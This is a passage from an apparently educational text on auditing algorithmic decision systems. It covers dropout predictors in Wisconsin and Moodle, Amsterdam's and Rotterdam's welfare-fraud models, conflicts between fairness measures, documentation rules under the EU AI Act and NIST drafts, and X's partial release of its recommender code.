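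The most direct way to get a comparison group is to assign the system at random. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran such a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, and roughly half of the schools introduced an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions and low grades. A later two-year trial with 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to follow most students to graduation.

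### Wisconsin's early warning system

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012, which gave researchers a chance to study the longer term. In *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, the department promised that the system would make schools more likely to intervene early and prevent dropout. DEWS used more than 40 facts about each student and their school, including test scores and family income, to estimate the student's probability of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled the student's risk as low, moderate or high, and the department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first.

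Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, first checked the predictions that Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) made for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97 per cent of the students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those at high risk. The AUROC was 0.80. The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, but students with higher scores graduated more often, so DEWS was valid as a way of ranking students.

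To find out whether it helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*, which takes advantage of the sharp boundaries between labels. DEWS adds a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, to a student's estimated probability p of graduating. If the sum is still below 0.785, the student gets the high-risk label, so the boundary lies at about p = 0.755. Students at 0.754 and 0.756 are practically alike, but only the student at 0.754 counts as high risk and gets priority. If the graduation rate jumps at the boundary, the label is the likely cause. The quantity to estimate is

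τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | p + 0.03 = 0.785],

where Y is 1 if a student with that label graduates on time and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over students at the boundary. The researchers fitted a line to the outcomes on each side and measured the gap between the two lines where they met the boundary.

Among 1,888 students near the boundary for the high-risk label, receiving the label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. But the evidence is also compatible with no effect. The utility claim therefore cannot be settled, even with data on more than 200,000 students,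 because only those close to a boundary provide the comparison.

The design also tests a narrower claim than the one the department made. It compares students with different DEWS labels, not Wisconsin with and without DEWS, so it would miss any benefit to students whose scores are far from the label boundaries. A second test, which looked more broadly for effects of the scores on students' outcomes, also couldn't rule out that there was no effect.

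The researchers also couldn't find out where any failure lay. Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). An auditor therefore can't distinguish a warning that nobody used from a tutoring programme that didn't work. Better logs of the model would not supply the missing evidence, which concerns what counsellors and teachers did.

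Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and median income. Each model picked out the 11 per cent of students it ranked most at risk. Of those picked by the first model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those picked by the second. Because many students in both groups did not graduate on time, the researchers argue that the same help would have raised the state's graduation rate about equally with either model. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site, that targeting whole schools would also be easier to act on.

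This argument assumes that help works about equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. Targeting by school also overlooks struggling students in successful districts, and the researchers warn against applying their result to places such as New York City, where the social geography may be very different. Still, the argument shows why an auditor should ask what alternative a utility claim compares the system with. A system that beats doing nothing may not beat a cheaper alternative, and if the claim names no alternative, the provider can choose the weakest one.

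The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the DEWS scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, it called this a pause to explore tools that would meet the current needs of school staff and students. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, published almost two years later, gives the system's dates as 2012 to 2023.

### Claims settled by looking, and legal claims

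Some ethics claims are easy to check because checking them takes no outcome data and hardly any statistics. An auditor can open the page that teachers see to check whether the system labels its predictions as the work of AI. The auditor can also look for the setting that lets students opt out and test whether it works.

Legal claims combine facts with a judgement about what the law requires. Suppose a university claims that its predictor complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The source code can show which data the software collects, and the university's procedures can show who may see the results and how long the university keeps them. Someone with legal knowledge has to decide whether the university has a valid reason to process the data. Measurements can't replace that decision, but an auditor can state which facts it depends on.

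Amsterdam, for example, built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, claims that the process includes "meaningful human intervention" before any decision. This matters legally because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. An auditor can easily confirm that an employee reviews each flagged application. It is harder to establish whether the review is meaningful, but the auditor might start by counting how often employees disagree with the model. If they never do, the model may be excellent, or the employees may be approving its selections without scrutiny.

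### Why fairness measures conflict

"The model is fair" could mean that it flags equal shares of two groups, that its flags are equally reliable in both, or that people who should not be flagged face the same risk of a false alarm in either group. These usually can't all be true, for arithmetic reasons that apply to people's judgements as much as to a model's.

Let p now stand for a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who will actually drop out. The *false positive rate* is FP / (FP + TN), the share of students who stay but whom the model flags anyway. It follows from the definitions that

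false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or finds no dropouts.

In the invented example, suppose that group A has 800 students and group B has 400, so the base rates are 20 and 10 per cent, and that the provider has improved the model to 80 per cent precision and recall in both groups. In group A, the model wrongly flags 32 of the 640 students who stay, or 5 per cent. In group B, it finds 32 dropouts and wrongly flags 8 of the 360 students who stay, or about 2 per cent. The provider could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 18 students in group B, but then only 32 of the 50 flags there would be correct, and precision would drop to 64 per cent. The shares of students flagged would still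 differ, because a model that is better than chance and has equal recall and false positive rates in both groups flags a larger share of the group with the higher dropout rate.

Anyone who claims that a system is fair therefore has to name the measure they used. In Wisconsin, two reasonable measures favoured different groups. Among students whose actual rate of on-time graduation was 80 per cent, DEWS gave White students a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. The scores for non-White students were closer to the actual rate, so it would have been true to claim that DEWS was at least as accurate for them. But a lower score means higher priority for help, so a school that followed the ranking would have helped White students before non-White students at equal risk.

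### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did name its measure for Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 after several Dutch scandals over biased fraud detection. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The city did not automatically reject flagged applicants, but investigators could demand their bank statements or visit their homes.

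The register entry claims that the model can assess better than an employee which applications need investigation (validity), that fewer people will therefore face unnecessary investigations (utility), and that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics (ethics). The city also projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

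For fairness, the city chose the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The results for its first model, which appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, show how much depended on this choice:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
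| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | FP / all | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on three of these measures, but the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants. The figures imply base rates of about 47 per cent for Dutch and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. The base rates are also doubtful, because they depend on employees' judgements of which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

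The city reduced the gap by *reweighting* the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite among applications that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city said later that its analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. A better model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, goes too far when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But no imperfect model can close all the gaps when base rates differ.

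In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It had expected fewer investigations but got more, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The model's bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports has no firm explanation for the reversal, which may be partly due to chance because there were so few applications in each group.

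These results contradict the claims about effectiveness and fewer investigations, and the false positive shares were not equal. The register's claim that the model treated groups more equally "than it does now" is harder to judge. According to the city's earlier analysis, caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the pilot's bias ran in the same direction as theirs. An auditor would need caseworkers' decisions on the same applications to compare the two. The article that the Pulitzer Center published describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening and that the city could no longer make the comparison.

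Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains the claim that the model assesses applications better than an employee can.

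## Documentation as evidence

Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check is easy to find and read, but it makes a claim that the city's own pilot contradicted. Any description that an auditee writes of its own system can have the same problem. Fernsel and colleagues call documentation the most essential type of evidence because auditors can obtain and understand it more easily than source code or logs. Those are good reasons to read documentation first, but they don't show that it is accurate.

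### Nine things to document

Fernsel and colleagues list three things to document for each subject of evidence:

| Subject | Item | What the documentation should contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Functions and limits | What the system does, and where it works badly or not at all |
| System | Design choices | Why the developers built it this way, and which policies and outside requirements they followed |
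| System | Organisational processes | How the provider managed the project and its risks |
| Model | Algorithm | The methods for training, validating and testing the model |
| Model | Parameters | Settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data |
| Model | Performance | Test results, and if possible a measure of confidence for each output |
| Data | Structure | The fields in the data and their formats |
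| Data | Provenance | Where the data came from, and how people selected, labelled and transformed it |
| Data | Quality | Gaps in the data, and the balance between classes such as dropouts and graduates |

The "parameters" here are mainly settings from the model configuration, which engineers call *hyperparameters*, and not weights.

Several of these items affect how an auditor should read the others. If a provider reports an F1 of 0.8 for a dropout predictor, but the provenance entry shows that all the test data came from full-time students, the auditor can conclude little about how well it works for part-time students. An auditor can also spot a possible problem from the design choices before anyone runs a test. An auditor who saw that the inputs to the first Epic Sepsis Model included antibiotics could have suspected that the model was partly following doctors' decisions.

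Much of this information is hard to recover later, because developers leave or forget why they rejected an alternative. Fernsel and colleagues therefore recommend writing an "accountability plan" during design that sets out what information to capture and how. The deployer has to do some of this work too, since only a university that has trained Moodle's dropout predictor can document the resulting model's data and performance.

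### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Several standard formats cover parts of the list. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, how the developers evaluated it, how well it performed for different groups and conditions, and where it may be unsuitable. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed the *datasheet*, a set of questions about a data set's purpose and contents, how its creators collected and processed it, and who maintains it.

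Developers of the most capable models now also publish *system cards*, which usually report tests of the model's abilities and risks and describe its safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, points out that the evidence most critical to a decision can remain inside the company. When it does, outside readers get the developer's conclusions but can't check them.

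With any of these formats, the auditor has to establish what the figures describe. A chatbot may combine a model with hidden instructions, a search index, outside tools and an output filter. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, a blog post, warns that a claim about "the model" may describe this whole system. Suppose a card reports that a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests. If the developer measured this with the filter on, the figure doesn't apply to a deployer who uses the model without it.

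### Article 11 and Annex IV of the AI Act

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and must keep it up to date. The documentation has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also give national authorities and *notified bodies*, the organisations that carry out third-party assessments, enough information to judge this for themselves. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which cover all three subjects:

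- for the system, its purpose, version, user interface and instructions, the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions, the arrangements for human oversight and risk management, and later changes;
- for the model, the general logic of its algorithms, what it optimises for, the performance metrics and why they are appropriate, and its accuracy for specific groups of people;
- for the data, its origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it.

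Annex IV also requires test logs, as well as test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. An authority can therefore compare the provider's summary of a test with a record of the test. The annex does not require evidence that using the system helps anyone, so a provider could complete the documentation for a dropout predictor without finding out whether the predictor reduces dropout.

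The European Union's July 2026 amendment changed Article 11 to let more companies supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form. Small and medium-sized companies already had this option, and it now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. Notified bodies must accept the simplified form. Annex IV still lists the same topics, but an auditor may find less under each.

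Two related changes also affect what an auditor will find. The technical documentation must include a plan for monitoring the system after release. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template for this plan. The amended Act replaces this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. The amendment also specifies the original provider's duties when another organisation turns an existing system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

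Article 11 does not require providers to publish any of this. A journalist or researcher who wants to audit a high-risk system still depends largely on what the provider chooses to release.

### NIST's draft templates

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers two voluntary templates for published documentation, one for data sets and one for models. The document, also known as AI 300-1, is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and expects that the next revision may be the last. It will then submit the text to the international standards process.

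The model template has eight main fields: identifying details, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. The template for data sets has seven. In both, only the identifying details are compulsory. A stricter version, the "default profile", breaks the fields into dozens of smaller ones, such as known limitations, results for each task and incident reports. But it only recommends that a provider report how it evaluated a model, and a document can conform without the recommended fields. A provider could therefore truthfully claim conformity for a model card that contains no performance figures. The default profile is stricter about data sets, requiring the provider to describe what a data set contains and how it came about and, if the data set has a defined use, to report how it assessed the data's quality and suitability.

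Amironesei and Dunietz keep most fields optional so that the templates suit many kinds of organisation. They also describe how the qualities a document should have can conflict. For example, details of the training data may help a user judge a model but may also expose the people in the data or help an attacker. Organisations that certify documents could make the recommended fields compulsory. Until they do, an auditor checking a claim of conformity should ask which version of the template it refers to and which fields the provider left empty.

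The templates do not cover whole systems. They define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes components such as the filters that screen a chatbot's answers. Amironesei and Dunietz consider system documentation less mature and leave it to future work. They found no principled reason to include some surrounding components and not others.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, disagrees with leaving systems out. It argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The gap is serious for an auditor because neither template has a dedicated field for the threshold at which a dropout score becomes a flag, or for the screen on which a teacher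 sees the flag, although a provider may add one.

### How much published documentation can outsiders verify?

Two papers from workshops at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tried to measure this. In one, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether outsiders could validate AI developers' claims using only the information released alongside them. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to judge whether someone else could reproduce each of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 13 of the claims (21 per cent) were directly verifiable. Better writing could fix two of the main obstacles, ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, but not the third, which was lack of access to what the developer had used in the evaluation.

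In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. On a three-point scale based on OECD policy, 38.1 per cent of the claims were well supported, 20.1 per cent were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated.

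Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for AI documentation in general. Even if Chaudhury's 61 claims had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 13 and 33 per cent. Chaudhury also devised the rubric, which sets a high bar. A developer may have a good reason to withhold test questions, such as preventing later models from training on them, but outsiders then can't repeat the test. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5 to 42.8 per cent for the well-supported claims. That interval accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that another person would have rated them differently. Mahule's sample also mixes developers' descriptions of their own models with reports by outside testers, so the total does not measure how well auditees document their own models.

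The two studies also measured different things, so the gap between 21 and 38 per cent doesn't mean one set of documents was better. A document can support a claim well without containing everything a reader would need to reproduce it. Neither figure measures how many claims were true.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their *foundation models*, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

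Part of the fall may come from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time. Cooperation may also affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including IBM, submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers prepared the reports for the other six. An auditor can use the index to see which companies disclose the least, but a high score does not guarantee that a company's disclosures are accurate.

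### What documents can settle

A provider's documentation is often stronger evidence against its claims than for them, because providers have a motive to present their systems favourably but little reason to invent faults. MoodleHQ, which leads Moodle's development, states that users should always know when AI is in use. Fernsel and colleagues rejected this claim because the screenshots in Moodle's own documentation include a warning to teachers that dropout predictions are uncertain, but no notice that AI produced them. Their conclusion was reasonable, but screenshots can be out of date, and an auditor with access to a Moodle site could quickly check the result by opening the page.

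Documents can also settle claims about what someone disclosed, promised or decided. An auditor can check whether Moodle tells users that the predictor works best for courses that run entirely online just by reading the manual. If a university claims to have had a policy on dropout predictions before it switched on the predictor, a reliably dated copy of the policy is enough to prove it. A claim that staff followed the policy needs other evidence.

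An accurate description of a system's setup can show what the system is able to do, but not what it did. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's list of permitted tools lets it send email to any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. This shows that the agent has wider permissions than it needs. But the list doesn't record any emails, so it can't confirm or refute the claim that every email in March complied with the policy.

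For claims about accuracy, benefit or equal treatment, documentation mainly helps the auditor design a test and interpret the result. Moodle's documentation thoroughly explains the theory behind the predictor's indicators, but MoodleHQ provides no studies to support its definitions of them, so the auditor can use the documentation to decide what to test but not to establish whether the definitions are right. When a document cites an outside study, the evidence is the study, and the auditor should read that instead of the provider's summary.

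### What makes a document credible

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, point out that AI companies in a race may be tempted to misrepresent their systems' performance or overstate their commitment to responsible development. This is easier when outsiders have limited access, which companies commonly justify by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. An auditor therefore needs ways to judge a document without taking its author's word.

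An auditor first checks whether the document describes the system under audit. The NIST draft's default profile requires a version number for every document and for any data set that outsiders can access, but only recommends one for models. An optional cryptographic signature lets an auditor confirm that a file is the one the document describes. For a running agent, Zhao and colleagues would compare the versions of the model, tool descriptions and controls in the agent's run records with those the operator documented. Without such records, the auditor may be relying on a document that accurately describes a different system.

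A document's value as evidence depends partly on when it was written. A risk assessment from before a system's release is evidence of what the provider knew at the time, while one written after the auditor's first letter may be an attempt to justify decisions already made. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to document continuously and to consider keeping partial drafts from milestones, which an auditor can ask to see. They also suggest that outsiders may trust a model more merely because they know its developer had a documentation process, even without seeing the documents, which is close to the trust in procedure that Michael Power feared.

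An auditor can question a document's named author, who has more reason to be careful if the law penalises errors. Under the AI Act, a provider that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined. The European Union's amendment applies the same rule to requests from the AI Office, the Commission department that now supervises some AI systems. These penalties only work if someone checks the information, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between the data disclosures that laws require and what authorities do to ensure that companies comply.

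A document is most credible when it agrees with evidence that its author did not write. Agreement between two documents is weak evidence if one writer copied from the other. Epic's performance figures for its second sepsis model became much more credible once outside researchers got similar results at four health systems. An auditor who can't check everything can test a random sample of statements against the code, the logs or a new experiment, and trust the rest less if some are wrong.

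Auditors can't find omissions by checking only what a document states. For example, Moodle's documentation doesn't mention a limit on the amount of training data, which researchers found only by reading the source code. The nine-part list lets auditors see at once when a provider has left out a whole topic, such as data quality, but it doesn't help them find a detail missing from a topic that is otherwise covered well.

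## Source code, model weights and data as evidence

Auditors can use raw sources (code, model weights and data) to check a system's documentation and to find what it leaves out. Moodle's documentation, for example, omits a limit on training data that anyone can find by reading the code. Fernsel and colleagues also found that the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data appear only in Moodle's source code.

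### What code can settle without the weights

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. If a program rejects loan applications from people over 70, an auditor can find the line of code that compares the applicant's age with 70. In a learned system, programmers write the code that trains and runs the model, but training sets the weights that determine its output.

Suppose two universities use the same code for a dropout model. Its only input, x, is 1 if a student posted in the course forum in the first week, and 0 otherwise. Both models calculate p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x)), and w₀ is 0 in both. At the first university, training sets w₁ to −2, so a student who posted has a predicted dropout risk of 12 per cent. At the second, where mostly struggling students use the forum, training sets w₁ to 1 and the predicted risk is 73 per cent. An auditor who has only the code can't tell at which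 university posting raises the predicted risk.

Code alone can settle a claim about a learned system only if the answer is the same for every possible set of weights. For example, if a model that flags students does not take gender as an input, no weights can make it give different scores to two students who differ only in gender. But the model may still flag women more often than men, because its weights may penalise something that is more common among women. An auditor has to run the model on data about real students to check that.

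With the code and the weights, an auditor can calculate the output for any input. In a logistic regression with a few inputs, the auditor can also read the effect of each input from its weight. Larger models combine their inputs in too many ways for that, so the auditor has to run them on many cases. The weights don't show whether the outputs are right, so the auditor also needs test data with known outcomes. Training data show which people the model was trained on and which groups were rare among them.

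### The code audit of Moodle 3.10.4

In 2022, Tagharobi and Simbeck, in *Introducing a Framework for Code based Fairness Audits of Learning Analytics Systems*, reported an audit of Moodle's analytics that used only public code and documentation. They wanted to determine whether the predictive system could be considered fair, and set three criteria:

1. *Direct discrimination*: does the software use protected attributes, such as gender or ethnicity, in making predictions?
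2. *Fair data processing*: do steps such as training and evaluation select and divide the data properly?
3. *Proper assumptions and parametrisation*: could any assumption or fixed value in the code lead to unfair results?

Moodle 3.10.4 has 2.6 million lines of code. The auditors narrowed this to the analytics component, which has about 35,000 lines, mostly in the programming language PHP. It contains 237 classes and about 1,300 functions. A function is a named piece of code that performs one task, and a class groups related functions and data. For each function, the auditors recorded its purpose, its inputs and outputs, and the other functions it calls. They did this by hand because the code has too few explanatory comments and automatic tools mainly detect programming errors and security holes. They also marked each function as relevant, probably relevant or not relevant to each criterion.

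To check for direct discrimination, the auditors marked 30 functions as relevant and 83 as probably relevant, then examined all 113. Only two used private details such as a student's name or picture, which could reveal gender, age or ethnicity, and neither function is involved in prediction. The auditors concluded that Moodle does not use protected attributes to make predictions.

The other two criteria required a different method, because a value set in one function can change the result of another. The auditors used a debugging environment to follow the functions in the order they run when Moodle creates, trains, evaluates, applies or deletes a model. They found that if the training data exceed 500 MB, Moodle cuts them off at that point without checking that the data it keeps are still diverse. If the records were sorted by department, whole departments could be left out.

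When evaluating a model, Moodle checks only that the data contain at least two examples of each outcome. A data set with 998 students who stayed and two who dropped out would pass, although two dropouts are too few to judge how well a model finds dropouts. Tagharobi and Simbeck also criticised Moodle for showing users only an F1 score. Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck add in *Where Is the Evidence?* that Moodle wrongly calls this score "accuracy".

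The finding on protected attributes is strong evidence because it holds whatever weights a site's model has. But it depends on the auditors having correctly excluded nearly 1,200 functions as irrelevant, and they concede that they can't completely rule out an influence from other parts of Moodle. It also applies only to the original version of the software, since any site can change the code or add its own indicators.

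Tagharobi and Simbeck also did not examine how a site's data affect fairness, what teachers do with the predictions, or how much the system misses by ignoring offline learning. They could not judge whether Moodle's two learning methods, logistic regression and a neural network, suit the task, because that requires real data. They still expected their three criteria together to "provide a measure for the fairness of the system", which is too optimistic, because a model could meet all three and overlook most of the dropouts among students who work offline. Fernsel and colleagues more cautiously hold that analysing the code cannot rule out bias.

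### Testing the configuration instead of the trained model

Moodle's evaluation mode uses real data to test the model configuration, not the model that a site is using. Fernsel and colleagues explain that it does this by training temporary models in ten rounds. The model that warns teachers may be one that the university trained a year earlier on different courses, and its weights may be quite different.

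An average F1 of 0.80 would therefore show that the configuration tends to work on this site's data. The model in use might do better or worse, and the particular data it was trained on might have given it a bias that the test models lack. Fernsel and colleagues call this kind of audit an approximation.

An auditor can still see from the configuration that social breadth is one of the inputs, for example, and ask whether it makes sense for part-time students who rarely talk to others online. But to find out whether the model overlooks those students, the auditor needs the trained model or its predictions. Fernsel and colleagues have written a plugin that preserves trained models for this purpose.

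### What X has released

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its recommender code several times since 2023. This code selects and ranks the posts in a user's "For You" feed. In the 2026 version, a neural network called Phoenix predicts how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it, block its author and so on. The software then combines these predictions into a score:

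score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)).

The *signal weights* in this formula determine how much each action counts. They are separate from the weights inside Phoenix, which come from training. X's releases have differed in which of these they include:

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal weights | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
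| Trained ranking model | Withheld | Withheld | "Mini" version only | No report of a full version |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Not in the release notes | No report of a release |

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter's 2023 release included code for training the models. But Twitter withheld even that code for most of the models that detect posts breaking its rules, because it feared people would use the code to evade detection.

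On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish "all code" that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports. The release left out the signal weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. Readers could see that a block lowers a post's score, but not by how much. The release also lacked the Phoenix model's internal parameters and training data, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. In May, X (2026) added software that anyone can run, with a small version of Phoenix.

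The release of 13 August 2026 restored the signal weights, added the model configuration and filters, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch article that Slashdot quotes. Pensler explains in *Auf GitHub* that the filters detect posts that may be harmful or break X's rules. Pensler's account of the release mentions neither the weights of the full Phoenix model nor its training data.

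According to Social Media Today, X said it wanted people to be able to check for themselves whether the platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular posts. The August release helps most with the first question. Users can read the filter code, and X is testing a tool that shows them any labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility.

Explaining why someone sees a particular post is harder. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. If the signal weights are 1 for a like, 40 for a copied link and 0 for all other actions, a post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a copied link scores 0.14. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a copied link scores 0.45 and ranks higher. An auditor can now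 check this arithmetic, but needs the full Phoenix model and the user's history to get the percentages for a real post.

Fairness is the hardest of the three to check. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that a model trained on biased data might be biased whatever factors its designers consider. X's move from written rules to learned ones makes bias harder to detect. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* recounts how, in 2023, readers of the code found multipliers for posts by verified users. X has since removed every hand-designed feature. Phoenix could learn to favour verified users without any line of code instructing it to.

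With the trained model and a user's history, an auditor could reproduce a prediction without seeing the training data, though the data might help to explain it. A former Twitter executive therefore went too far in telling Fortune (2023) that opening the algorithm would require opening the training set, which was "impossible for Twitter to do". An auditor can check some claims without the trained model. For example, X says that Phoenix's score for a post doesn't depend on which other posts it is ranking at the time. The code is enough to check this, because it prevents the network from comparing the posts, whatever its weights are.

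All of these checks depend on X running the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that earlier offers of transparency fell short. Without a third-party check, an auditor has to take X's word that the published signal weights are the ones in use.

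### Rotterdam's welfare-risk model

In Rotterdam, journalists obtained a trained model as well as its code. From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of "fraud", a label that also covered unintentional violations. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, which published its investigation with WIRED in 2023, had asked governments across Europe for code, models and data from similar systems. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam shared its code. It handed over the model file when it faced possible court action (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

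The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but it sent charts of each variable as a web page. The page's code contained the records behind the charts, without names or postcodes. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) calls this a stroke of luck after nearly two years of work. The records did not show whether investigators had found fraud.

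Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs and consisted of 500 *decision trees*, each of which sorts people using up to nine yes-or-no questions. Nobody could work out its behaviour by reading the trees, so the journalists ran it. They counted the top 10 per cent of scores as high risk, as the city had, and tested two definitions of fairness. *Statistical parity* means that two groups have the same chance of a high-risk score:

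P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0),

where d is 1 for a high-risk score and G is the group. *Controlled statistical parity* requires this among people whose other characteristics C are the same:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c).

To test the second definition for gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Only gender differed between the copies, so any difference in scores had to come from it. People were 1.25 times as likely to count as high risk when set to female as when set to male. In a similar test of language skills, people were about 2.2 times as likely to count as high risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch.

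The two definitions can give very different results. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the training data, but when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the corresponding factor was 1.09. Much of the difference came from other characteristics that often accompany having children, such as having been in a relationship.

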